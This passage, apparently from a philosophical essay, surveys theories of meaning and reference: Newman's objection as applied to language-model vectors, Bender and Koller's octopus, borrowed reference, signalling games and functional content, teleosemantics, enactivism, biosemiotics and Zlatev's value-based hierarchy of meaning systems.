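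Not everyone thinks the objection is fatal to Russell. In *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, Lutz (2017) gives Russell's claim a second reading, on which we know how the objects relate to one another but not which objects they are. Read this way, the claim is far from trivial. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, argues that knowledge of structure is informative and may be the most that science can hope for. But a theory of meaning has to explain why "sheep" is about sheep, and knowledge of structure alone does not explain this.

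The obvious remedy is to forbid invented relations like glim. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models' word vectors with recordings of brain activity, points out that Newman's objection works only if we posit some relation without specifying which. That comparison uses the same relation for the vectors and the recordings. Søgaard (2025) similarly replies in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that the relation between a model's vectors is fixed, because it is the cosine.

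This answer works well for brain recordings because they, like the vectors, are lists of numbers. But we can't compute a cosine between sheep and coins, so we still have to say which relation between them corresponds to the one between the vectors. Søgaard requires a model's relations to be interpretable, meaning that some must match dimensions we can recognise, such as distance in time. This rules out glim, but it also brings back a human standard, which could exclude a system that organises the world by real relations people have never noticed. It would be better to require relations that help explain something, whether or not people recognise them. With that restriction, a vocabulary of 50,000 words would fit far fewer sets of things than our three words do, though perhaps still more than one.

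### The octopus and the coconut

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known argument that relations among signs are not enough for meaning. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who exchange messages by telegraph. A super-intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the underwater cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place.

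The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but its skill with the word wouldn't help it pick out a coconut from a heap of objects. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

The octopus is in a better position than the man in the Chinese Room, because it finds the patterns for itself. But it has only relations among signals, so Newman's objection applies to it. Bender and Koller were writing about models that learn from text alone, so their argument doesn't directly cover models that also learn from pictures, such as those Braun and colleagues used to draw an elephant.

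Piantadosi and Hill reply that the story assumes that meaning depends on reference. "Justice" doesn't refer to a physical object, and "perpetual motion machine" can't refer to anything, but both have meanings. In their view, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as how one looks. The examples show that some words can have meaning without reference, but they don't explain what makes "coconut" about coconuts, which do exist.

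Another problem with the octopus test is that people fail it too. Putnam observed that many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points to an elm and says "this is a beech", we take the statement to be false, so the speaker's word "beech" still refers to beeches. A speaker can therefore have a word for a thing without being able to pick it out.

### Borrowing reference

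*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) builds on such cases. In its example, Luke knows of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only from one sentence, which says that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats this in a text message. Gödel actually proved it, but as in Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt, the name still refers to the person at the start of the causal chain, so Luke's message is a false statement about Peano.

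A language model's training text has the same kind of history, and this may be enough for the model's words to refer too. The history would also determine what our three vectors represent. One of them represents sheep both before and after the turn, because it came from text by people who used "sheep" for sheep. This answers Newman by adding history to the relations, so it doesn't support the view that relations alone are enough.

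Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it is using. Belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do. They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, and they leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but they warn against holding it to a higher standard than a small child.

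They end with an imaginary person, Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. He can only read text on a screen and reply through his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that when he writes "Peano", he refers to Peano. A sceptic can point out that Izzy has a human brain and badly wants to leave, which may be what makes his words meaningful. But the sceptic would then have to give up the argument that models can't refer *because* they have never seen or touched anything, since that is largely true of Izzy.

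If reference is this easy to inherit, the octopus's word "coconut" also refers to coconuts. The word would then have content even though the octopus doesn't fully understand it, and perhaps doesn't understand it at all.

### Matching the world

Signs might also connect to the world if the relations among them mirror relations among things. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models trained on text and compared the models' internal activity with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. The match was modest but better than chance.

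As with Othello-GPT's board, the system also has to use the match. Williams thinks a match gives a state content only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at some task. For example, rats have *place cells*, each most active in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so they form a kind of map, which a rat may use to plan a short route to its goal.

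It is harder to say what a model does with a map of colours when its only task is to produce text. People's use of colour words partly mirrors the colours themselves. The model's map may match the colours only because the model has learned that usage, and that usage may be enough to explain its success. Williams thinks such models may still represent real things, but we can't infer this from the match.

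Piantadosi and Hill mention a study by Patel and Pavlick in which a few examples linking words to the world were enough for language models to align the rest of their structure with it. This is encouraging for the view that relations matter, because most of the alignment relied on relations the models had already learned, although the models still needed the examples.

A match between different media is also poor evidence of contact with reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that pictures of dragons share a structure with recordings of a dragon's roar, although dragons don't exist.

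### Sorting the positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by two questions: whether language models have *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and whether they have *referential semantics*, which connects text with the world. Søgaard reads the philosopher Patrick Butlin and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Mollo and Millière, as saying that a model's words can refer only if the model has also learned from human feedback, as chatbots have.

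| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| 3 | Yes | Through a structural match | Søgaard's earlier papers |
| 4 | Yes | Through a community's use | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback | Butlin; Mollo and Millière |
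| 6 | Yes | Through both a match and a community | Søgaard |

Søgaard's case against position 2 relies on the finding that researchers can line up the word vectors of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary without using any translations. The mapping between the languages is often simple, much like our quarter turn. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations among words.

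If the words of two languages stand in similar relations, those relations alone could be enough to match the words up. Someone who knew neither French nor English might discover in this way that "mouton" goes with "sheep" without knowing that either word refers to an animal. Such a match supports what Søgaard calls *weak* referential semantics, a link between two sets of representations, but not a link between the words and the animals.

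Søgaard argues against position 5 by imagining a model that works so well that training on human feedback changes nothing in it. The resulting chatbot has exactly the same parameters as the original model, yet position 5 implies that only the chatbot's words refer. If people copied both and shared them online, some copies would have referential semantics and others wouldn't, depending on their history. Søgaard finds this absurd. It would be strange if understanding differed in this way, but it is less strange for reference, which can depend on history, as in Putnam's Twin Earth story.

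Søgaard also thinks that position 4 makes understanding too easy to achieve. A model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would still have the right causal connection to human text. This would be a serious objection to an account of understanding, but Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer. Words can refer even when whatever produced them understands nothing, as when a photocopier reproduces a name.

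Position 6 has the advantage of allowing for the possibility that different words need different explanations. Søgaard suggests explaining the meaning of colour words by a structural match and the meaning of proper names by a community's use of them. This is plausible, since colours form an orderly space, but nothing in the structure of a language singles out Peano.

### What compression leaves behind

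Even if a model's words refer, training may remove another kind of link with the world. Kelly (2026), in *Statistical Structure and the Failure of Pointing*, argues that training preserves whatever recurs across many texts. A model can therefore learn what citations look like and which sorts of claims they follow. But the connection between "Smith (2019)" and what Smith reported is a fact about one text. According to Kelly, training doesn't preserve that connection, so a model that writes "Smith (2019)" is continuing the text in a likely way without tracing the claim to its evidence. Larger models only write more convincing citations. A system that looks up documents can supply the missing connection, but Kelly regards the lookup as a separate mechanism that engineers added to the model.

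Kelly says this isn't a claim about reference. The name in the citation could still refer to Smith by inheritance, as Luke's word refers to Peano. That would explain why a made-up finding is a false statement about Smith's work rather than a meaningless string.

In the companion paper *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly accepts that models have a rich internal organisation but argues that their outputs lack the links to evidence that normally justify a claim. This argument is persuasive for obscure sources but less so for famous ones, because thousands of texts repeat the findings of famous sources and models memorise some of their training data word for word.

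Kelly could reply that a memorised finding still isn't a path to the evidence. But few people can say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France, and we don't conclude that they lack this knowledge or that their words mean nothing. Kelly compares the model with a scholar who has read the source and judged what it supports. People cite that way when they are being careful, and a test for meaning that required it would be a case of what Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

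## Signals, functions and the possibility of error

A language model's word "Paris" may borrow its reference from the people who wrote the training text, but not all reference can be borrowed. Grice explained the meaning of signs by speakers' intentions, which already have content. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, considers the reverse order. If we could explain how a simple signal gets its content without assuming that anybody has thoughts, we might then explain thoughts as signals inside a brain.

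### Lanterns and urns

In 1775, Paul Revere arranged for lanterns in a Boston church tower to show how the British were coming, "one if by land, two if by sea". According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, simple cases like this code were where the philosopher David Lewis began in his book *Convention* (1969). A *Lewis signalling game* has the following parts:

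- *States* of the world, such as an attack by land or by sea.
- A *sender*, who can see which state it is but can only send *signals*.
- A *receiver*, who can see only the signals but can choose between *acts*.
- *Payoffs*, which depend on whether the act suits the state. In the simplest games, both players get the same payoff.

If both players take one lantern to mean land, neither can do better by changing policy while the other does not. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The opposite code would work equally well, so the lanterns have their meaning only by convention.

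Lewis assumed that the players are rational and know this about each other. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, replaces their reasoning with natural selection or simple learning. Imagine two birds that feed together. One sits on a branch and can see whether a hawk is near. The other is on the ground, where it can hide or go on feeding. The first bird has two calls, A and B, which mean nothing yet. In one of Skyrms's models, draws from urns stand in for the birds' choices:

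1. The sender has an urn for "hawk" and an urn for "no hawk". Each starts with one ball for call A and one for call B.
2. The receiver has an urn for each call. Each starts with one ball for hiding and one for feeding.
3. A coin toss decides whether a hawk is near. The sender draws a ball from the matching urn and gives that call. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that call and acts on it.
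4. Both birds put their balls back. If the act suited the state, each also adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used.

At first the birds succeed only by luck. After one success with call A when a hawk is near, the probability that the sender chooses call A for the next hawk rises from one in two to two in three. Mathematicians have proved that in this simplest game the process converges on a perfect code with probability one. Chance determines whether call A ends up as the hawk call or the all-clear.

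Neither bird has to understand the calls or intend anything by them. Skyrms concludes that all meaning is natural meaning, because evolution and learning are natural processes that create conventions. In his view, Grice's distinction is really between conventional and unconventional meaning.

### What a call does to the odds

Skyrms measures a signal's content by how much the signal changes the probability of each state. He divides the probability of the state given the signal by its probability without the signal, then takes the logarithm to base 2. The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if it makes the state less likely. A result of 1 means the signal doubles the state's probability.

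Suppose the states are equally likely and the sender has imperfect eyesight. It gives call A with probability 0.9 when there is a hawk and 0.2 when there isn't.

- The overall probability of call A is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.
- Given call A, the probability of a hawk is 0.45 / 0.55, or about 0.818.
- Given call A, the probability of no hawk is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.182.
- The content for "hawk" is log₂(0.818 / 0.5), or about +0.71 bits.
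- The content for "no hawk" is log₂(0.182 / 0.5), or about −1.46 bits.

The content of call A is the whole list, (+0.71, −1.46). To find how much information the call carries, we average the two numbers, weighted by the probabilities given the call. This comes to about 0.32 bits, compared with 1 bit for a call that never went wrong.

This calculation doesn't refer to a mind, so it works equally well for bacteria. It doesn't refer to the receiver's success either, so the calls would carry just as much information about hawks if the bird on the ground always fed when there was a hawk and hid when there wasn't.

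### Why the call can't be false

If the sender gives call A when there is no hawk, we would naturally call it a false alarm. But its content on Skyrms's measure is still (+0.71, −1.46), which correctly describes how the call changes the odds. The calculation already allows for false alarms through the figure of 0.2. More false alarms would make the call less informative, but not false.

Skyrms also defines *propositional* content, the kind a sentence can express. A signal has it if the signal rules out at least one state, and the content is that one of the remaining states is the case. Call A would mean *there is a hawk* only if the sender never gave it without one. As Birch points out, no signal can have false content on this account. For the content to be false, the sender would have to give the call in a state it rules out, but the call rules out only states in which the sender never gives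 it.

We could relax the rule, so that call A means *hawk* because it makes a hawk at least 80% likely. Birch follows Fred Dretske in rejecting this. Suppose the call makes a hawk 82% likely and rain 82% likely, and that hawks and rain are independent. The call would then mean *hawk* and mean *rain*, but not *hawk and rain*, because both together are only about 67% likely.

Skyrms does define *misinformation*: a signal contains it if the signal lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that a signal can meet this definition merely by leaving something out. If a bird gives the same call for hawks and cats, the call raises the probability of a cat even when the danger is a hawk. Yet the call conveys only that one of the two is near, which is true.

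Godfrey-Smith suggests treating the new probabilities as an estimate and measuring how far they are from the truth. For call A, the distance is about 0.29 bits when there is a hawk and about 2.46 bits when there isn't. This is useful, but a larger distance doesn't make the call false, just as a dry day doesn't make a forecast of an 82% chance of rain false.

### The bee's dance

Biological functions allow for failure. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is its function. A damaged heart that can't pump still has that function. This gives us a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, unlike the one Dennett's coin detector got from its users. It also helps with a problem for the pattern criterion, since a history of selection or learning may determine what a system ought to do when a pattern alone can't.

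Ruth Millikan built a theory of content on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that she treats every representation as a message between a sender and a receiver that evolution or learning has adapted to each other. The sender and receiver may be two animals or two parts of one animal. To find a signal's content, we look at past occasions when the receiver's response helped preserve receivers of its kind, and ask what the signal had to correspond to for the response to help in the usual way.

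The direction and length of each straight run in a honeybee's dance vary with the direction and distance of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. These flights have fed the hive only when there was nectar at the place matching the dance, so the dance means that there is nectar at that place. The rule that matches dances to places also gives meaning to a dance that no bee has performed before. If the nectar is gone, the dance is false, because it still means that there is nectar there.

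A signal doesn't have to be very reliable to have a meaning. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger, and their neighbours dive. Even if most slaps were false alarms, the slap would still mean danger, since only the dives that saved a beaver explain why beavers respond to it. The receiver doesn't have to understand anything, either. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that Millikan doesn't seem to require the receiver to be a cognitive system.

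### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Most are insects, but the frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the state in its visual system represents, and functional theories disagree about that.

For Millikan, the receiver is the mechanism that moves the tongue, whose function is to feed the frog. It performed that function only when there was something to eat, so the state means *frog food here*, and it is false of the pellet. Karen Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to respond to. That system can't detect nutrition, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. So she thinks the state means *something small, dark and moving*, which is true of the pellet. Her theory still allows for mistakes, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's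 hand or its own legs.

Paul Pietroski invented a story to show that theories like Millikan's assign the wrong contents. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the state means *no snorf here*. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and it would happily walk over to a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. Millikan accepts the implication and asks how a tortoise could see something as food if a state can represent only what causes it, since nutritional value is invisible.

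Critics also ask why the frog's state doesn't mean *food that isn't infected*, since infected flies didn't help its ancestors. Millikan answers that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection. This reply seems fair, because being small and dark is some evidence that a thing is food but doesn't indicate whether the food is healthy.

Philosophers have proposed many other solutions, but *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of them is convincing. Part of the disagreement may come from different interests. Someone studying how the frog's eye works has good reason to describe what the eye detects, while someone studying why frogs snap at all has good reason to mention food.

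As with Davidson's dog and its tree, our uncertainty doesn't show that the state has no content. But the uncertainty is a more serious problem here, because functions were supposed to determine whether a signal is wrong, and for the pellet they support both answers.

### What keeps a signal in use

Birch has a different worry about functions, that a false signal isn't always a malfunction. An animal that deceives another may be working properly. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, deal with this by asking which states of the world help keep the sender and receiver using a signal. They call the result *functional content* and regard it as a second kind of content alongside Skyrms's.

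To calculate it, we first find the *baseline*, the average payoff when the receiver does as well as it can without signals. We then look for states in which the sender gives the signal and the receiver's response leaves both of them above the baseline. We weight each of these states by its probability given the signal and by how far the payoff exceeds the baseline. The definition applies only if some selection process maintains the arrangement.

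Suppose each of our two birds gets 1 point if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't. Without calls, the bird on the ground can do no better than always hide or always feed, so the baseline is 0.5. When it hears call A it hides, which earns 1 point if there is a hawk and 0 if there isn't. The birds score above the baseline only when there is a hawk, so the functional content of call A is *hawk*. The call is now false whenever there is no hawk, even though its informational content hasn't changed.

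Shea and colleagues apply this to deception with a model of courtship. Females do best to mate with high-quality males, while every male wants to mate. Males can give a display that is a greater burden on low-quality males. If a third of the males are high quality and always display, and half of the others display too, a female who sees the display has only an even chance that the male is high quality. With the payoffs in the model, nobody can gain by changing strategy as long as females accept half of the males that display. Both sides gain from mating only when the male is high quality, so the display means that he is high quality, and half of the displays are false. A low-quality male that displays deceives the female if she accepts him, and has only attempted to deceive her if she refuses.

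The definition gives a stranger result in another of their examples, which has three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender and receiver get the same payoffs:

| State | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The sender and receiver do best if the sender uses the first signal in states 1 and 2 and the second in state 3, and the receiver responds to the first with act 1 and to the second with act 3. Without signals, the receiver would always choose act 3, for an average payoff of 4. Act 1 earns 7 in state 1 but only 4 in state 2, the same as this baseline. So the functional content of the first signal is *state 1*.

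It seems to follow that the signal is false every time the sender gives it in state 2, although the players are cooperating as well as they can. Shea and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and treat the courtship display as their first case of a false signal. If act 1 earned 4.1 in state 2, the signal would mean *state 1 or state 2* and would never be false. A tenth of a point shouldn't make so much difference. Shea and colleagues present the formula as provisional, and a better baseline might solve the problem.

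Other repairs give similar results in clear cases. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, accept that content can differ from information, and propose that a signal's content depends on the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. The male and the sender share an interest only when she is a *Photinus* female. On this account, as on the functional one, the flash therefore means that she is a *Photinus* female, and the predator's flash is false.

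Birch suggests that a signal means what it would indicate if the animals moved to the nearest code with a separate signal for each state. Skyrms and Barrett object that a signal could then mean a state in which no sender ever uses it, if the nearest such code assigns it to that state.

All these signals are also far simpler than sentences. The birds' calls have no meaningful parts to recombine. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) tries to narrow the gap with models of receivers that learn from the separate parts of a complex signal.

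### Why Shea begins below the level of belief

Nicholas Shea extends this approach to brains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He begins with *sub-personal* representations, which belong to parts of a person or animal rather than to the whole. When you reach for a cup, for example, your brain tracks where your hand is, usually without your thinking about it.

We start with sub-personal states, although beliefs are more familiar, because people can be conscious of their beliefs, put them into words and defend them to others, and we could easily mistake one of these further features for part of what content is. Sub-personal states often have none of these features, yet scientists explain a great deal of behaviour by what these states represent. We also have few firm intuitions about their contents, so we can judge a theory by how well it explains behaviour rather than by whether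 it sounds right. Shea and colleagues give a similar reason for setting common-sense intuitions aside when they study signals.

Shea's theory has three main conditions. The system must produce some outcome *robustly*, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must have *stabilised* that outcome, although Shea also allows for functions that come from design. The system must also produce the outcome using internal states that stand in a useful relation to the world, such as a correlation. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, while one that also closes them when the light changes just about meets it. An ordinary thermostat presumably fails it, because it has only one way to detect the cold.

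A critic could say that Shea has explained only sub-personal content, not the content of beliefs. Shea accepts that beliefs may need a further account. His method neither defines content by the human case nor starts from it, but it can't rule out that human thought has its own kind of content.

### Whether covariation is content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that states this simple have no content. They hold that a state has content only if there are conditions under which it would be true or accurate, and that covariation doesn't supply any. A tree's rings covary with its age, for example, but they can't be true or false. Hutto and Myin grant that evolution can direct a frog's behaviour at flies, but deny that this makes the frog represent flies. In their view, content begins with language-like practices in which people hold what they say to shared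 standards.

Isaac (2018) replies that standard information theory already contains an adequate notion of content, namely natural meaning. This doesn't fully answer Hutto and Myin, because tree rings have natural meaning too.

Functional theorists can agree with the slogan, since they don't equate content with covariation. The courtship display leaves the female with even odds, but it still has a definite functional content. Hutto and Myin reply that evolution can't supply truth conditions either. It favoured frogs that caught flies, and it made no difference whether their states meant *food* or *small, dark and moving*. The long dispute over what the frog's states mean supports them on this point.

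The bee's dance is a harder case for Hutto and Myin. To explain why a bee flew 600 metres to an empty field, and why the flight failed, we have to mention the place that corresponds to the dance and the absence of the nectar that this kind of flight depends on. That is very close to saying that the dance was inaccurate. They could accept all this and still refuse to call it content, but the disagreement would then be partly about terminology. Shea and colleagues themselves allow that functional content may be only a forerunner of real semantic properties.

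Hutto and Myin also have to explain how language-like practices began among creatures whose states had no content. Skyrms's urn model may help them, because its birds learn to coordinate without representing anything beforehand. Both sides can accept the model's account of how a useful code can arise and still disagree about whether the first hawk call already had content.

### Burge and perceptual constancy

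Tyler Burge sets a lower threshold for representation in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He thinks that representation begins with perception, which is marked by *constancy*, the ability to register the same property of a thing despite changes in the stimulation it causes. When a friend walks away from you, the image on your eye gets smaller, but you don't see your friend shrinking. Bees and some other simple animals have constancies, so representation doesn't require language. Bacteria merely respond to what reaches their surface, so on his account they don't represent anything.

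Burge also objects that biological success isn't the same as accuracy, since an animal prone to false alarms may survive better. Functional theorists can agree, because they use success to work out what a signal means without counting every useful signal as true. A bird's false alarm is still false even if hiding happens to save the bird from a cat.

Constancy may not be necessary for every kind of content. Burge's condition suits perception, where a system has to represent a stable object despite changing stimulation. But the hawk call is a signal between two animals, and it can have a function and be false however the receiver hears it. Shea's robustness condition also partly overlaps with constancy, since both require a system to respond in the same way to different inputs.

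Burge's point is strongest for the simplest organisms. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. Dretske wondered whether this was a mistake, but he couldn't decide whether the magnets' function was to indicate the low-oxygen mud or only the direction of the magnetic field. If it is the field, the bacteria made no mistake. We can explain what happened without deciding, because once we know which way the magnet pulled them, saying that they misjudged where the oxygen was adds nothing to the explanation.

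## Meaning as what matters to a living system

A bar magnet can steer a marine bacterium up into oxygen-rich water that kills it. Whether or not the bacterium misjudged where the oxygen was, the oxygen was bad for it. Some biologists and philosophers think meaning begins with what is good or bad for an organism. They explain this significance first and hope to use it to explain content, or what the organism's internal states represent.

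### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

Certain bacteria tumble about in water until they happen to point towards a higher concentration of sugar, and then swim that way. Receptors in the cell's membrane detect the sugar, and rotating filaments push the cell along. *Grounding cognition* describes a control mechanism that works across sugar concentrations varying over five orders of magnitude and also responds to how much energy the cell has.

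Varela (1997), in *Patterns of Life*, argues that sucrose is food only because a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to stay alive. A chemist could explain both processes without calling sucrose food. In Varela's terms, the bacterium and a rock in the same water both have an *environment*, their physical surroundings as an observer would describe them, but only the bacterium has a *world*, the surroundings as they bear on it.

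This is the central example of the *enactive approach*, which holds that living things give their surroundings significance by acting to keep themselves alive. Thompson and Stapleton (2008), in *Making Sense of Sense-Making*, call behaviour that responds to this significance *sense-making*. They stress that the value of sugar lies in its relation to the bacterium, not in the sugar molecules themselves.

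That can't be the whole explanation, because sugar dissolving in water is also a relation, yet it is neither good nor bad for the water. The enactive approach has to explain what a bacterium has that water lacks.

### Why self-maintenance might create a standpoint

This view of meaning starts from *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A cell's chemical reactions make the cell's components, including its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions going by holding their ingredients together. In 1974, Varela and two colleagues simulated a simple version on a grid. A catalyst turned particles into links, the links joined into chains, and a chain could close into a loop that the catalyst couldn't cross. When part of the loop decayed, the same process could repair it.

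Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, gets from self-production to cognition in five steps, roughly as follows:

1. The simplest living thing is a bounded network of reactions that produces itself and its boundary.
2. Such a network is an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
3. An individual of this kind has its own range of things it can interact with.
4. Those things attract or repel it, and so have significance for it. This is sense-making.
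5. Sense-making is cognition, in the minimal sense of perceiving and acting in ways that keep the organism going.

The fourth step needs more than self-production. A self-producing network either continues or stops, which doesn't explain why more sugar is better than less, or how a bacterium can be unhealthy but still alive. Thompson and Stapleton therefore add Ezequiel Di Paolo's condition of *adaptivity*, which requires the system to also regulate itself according to whether its conditions are improving or getting worse. Barandiaran and Moreno similarly argue that metabolism can be a source of norms, but that adaptivity requires a separate regulatory subsystem within the organism.

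A candle flame shows why this condition matters. The flame helps sustain itself by melting the wax that feeds it, but it does nothing to avoid going out when the wax runs low.

Adding adaptivity gives us a good reason to say that sugar is good *for the bacterium*, and not merely good by our standards. Even if nobody were watching, a poison would break down the processes that sustain the bacterium, and the bacterium might swim away. It has a standpoint in a thin sense, since some changes are better for it than others. It doesn't follow that the bacterium feels anything. Thompson doesn't think that sense-making has to be conscious, and in *Could all life be sentient?* (2022) he distinguishes the ability to respond to a stimulus from the ability to feel. The phrase "matters to" makes this distinction easy to forget, because people usually have feelings about what matters to them.

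Margaret Boden objects that calling all life cognitive confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson replies that every living organism is adapted, so adaptation is a constant background condition, whereas cognition is the activity that maintains it. But repairing a membrane also helps maintain adaptation, and few people would call that cognition. Thompson and Stapleton leave open whether to call bacterial sense-making cognitive or "proto-cognitive". We can accept the first four steps without deciding this.

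### The Umwelt, and where signs begin

Varela's distinction between environment and world resembles an older idea of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each organism lives in its own *Umwelt*, a world made up of what is significant to it. *Enacting Environments* gives the example of a butterfly among leaves, nectar and birds. On one view it discusses, the butterfly represents these things only as rest, food and threat.

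Researchers in *biosemiotics*, the study of signs in living things, combine this idea with Peirce's theory that a sign needs an interpretant. They hold that signs and life began together, as Zhou (2025) explains in *Biosemiotics, code biology, and operational interpretation*. Jesper Hoffmeyer and Claus Emmeche argued in 1991 that a fertilised egg interprets its DNA. On their view, the DNA is a set of signs only because the egg uses it to build an organism.

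Marcello Barbieri, formerly the editor of the journal *Biosemiotics*, agrees that there is meaning in cells but denies that they interpret anything. He thinks interpreting means choosing between meanings according to context, which requires memory and a brain. Cells instead have *codes*. When a cell makes a protein, small molecules called transfer RNAs match each three-letter "word" of the genetic message with an amino acid. Barbieri considers this a code because the pairing is arbitrary, since different transfer RNAs could have paired the same words with other amino acids. Copying DNA into RNA isn't a code in this sense, because the DNA sequence directly determines the RNA sequence.

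In *Is the cell a semiotic system?* (2007), Barbieri concluded from such adaptor molecules that the cell has signs. Five years later, he left the journal and founded a separate field, code biology, with eleven colleagues.

Barbieri doesn't seem to think a code alone is enough either. In *Life is Semiosis*, he says that a computer contains codes but isn't a system of signs. The difference is presumably that people make a computer's codes, while a cell makes its own. This brings his view closer to the enactive one than the disagreement over interpretation suggests.

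Zhou argues that code biology can't explain mistakes. If a transfer RNA carries the wrong amino acid, we call it an error, but the molecules would behave the same way if they were correctly following a slightly different code. Barbieri answers that the cell is the *codemaker*. Zhou replies that if the cell gives the code its meaning, the cell is interpreting after all. Barbieri could appeal to natural selection instead, as Millikan does, but he insists that natural conventions are different from natural selection.

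The rest of the dispute looks mostly verbal. Barbieri complains that biosemioticians find interpretation in cells only because they have defined it to be there. Zhou responds that human examples mislead us into thinking of interpretation as a second, higher act in which someone takes a signal to be a sign. If we avoid the word "interpretation", both sides can agree about what the cell does with its DNA, though they would still need to explain what makes a pairing wrong.

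Some researchers would put the threshold for interpretation below the cell. *Empirical demonstration of environmental sensing in catalytic RNA* treats an RNA molecule's response to one metal ion as interpretation, because that ion is a sign of which other ions are present. If this counts as interpretation, signs could be older than cells, but we would need a further argument that anything mattered to the first molecules that responded to them.

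### Four kinds of meaning system

In Zlatev's *A hierarchy of meaning systems based on value*, meaning is a relation between an individual and its environment, and something has meaning for the individual only if it has value for it. "Value" here means what is good or bad for the individual. The theory distinguishes four kinds of system, each of which includes the ones before it:

| Kind | Source of values | Communication | Learning | Examples |
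|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-based | Inborn | Fixed signals, if any | None | Bacteria, plants, flatworms |
| Association-based | Inborn, tuned by experience | Partly learned signals | Conditioning, reward | Reptiles, birds, most mammals |
| Icon-based | Also conventions learned by imitation | Gestures that resemble what they mean | Imitation | Apes raised among people, infants from about 9 months |
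| Symbol-based | Also values acquired through language | Arbitrary symbols, stories | Reflection | Children from about 18 months, adults |

Emotions appear at the second level, though Zlatev allows that an animal could have them without being conscious of them. Social conventions appear at the third, so a handshake can have value without helping anyone survive. At the fourth level, values can work against survival, as in suicide sects.

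Human language is therefore the most elaborate kind of meaning but not the standard for the others. Zlatev says that sunlight is meaningful to a plant in a very literal sense. Still, the upper three levels are also the stages a child goes through in learning to speak, and the theory ranks other creatures by how close they come to human language. Someone more interested in chemical communication would probably have divided the levels differently, and plants might have ranked higher.

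Zlatev thinks a machine can have meaning of its own only if it has an internal value system that determines what is right for the machine as a whole. Luc Steels and Paul Vogt built robots that developed a shared vocabulary by playing naming games. Zlatev denies that the words meant anything to the robots, because the experimenters had decided in advance what counted as success. The same reasoning applies to today's chatbots, since his theory holds that manipulating symbols is meaningless without the levels beneath it.

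The robot Kismet, which reacts to people and toys according to what currently interests it, does better. Zlatev places it at the first level because it has a motivational system but doesn't learn. But Zlatev concludes that a machine has meaning of its own only to the degree that its values help to preserve it, and there is no sign that Kismet's interest in toys helps to preserve Kismet. The condition also looks stricter than the one for people, for whom a handshake can have meaning without helping to keep them alive. Zlatev could answer that people's social values are built on bodily ones, whereas Kismet's interests have no such basis.

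### Starting from human beings or from life

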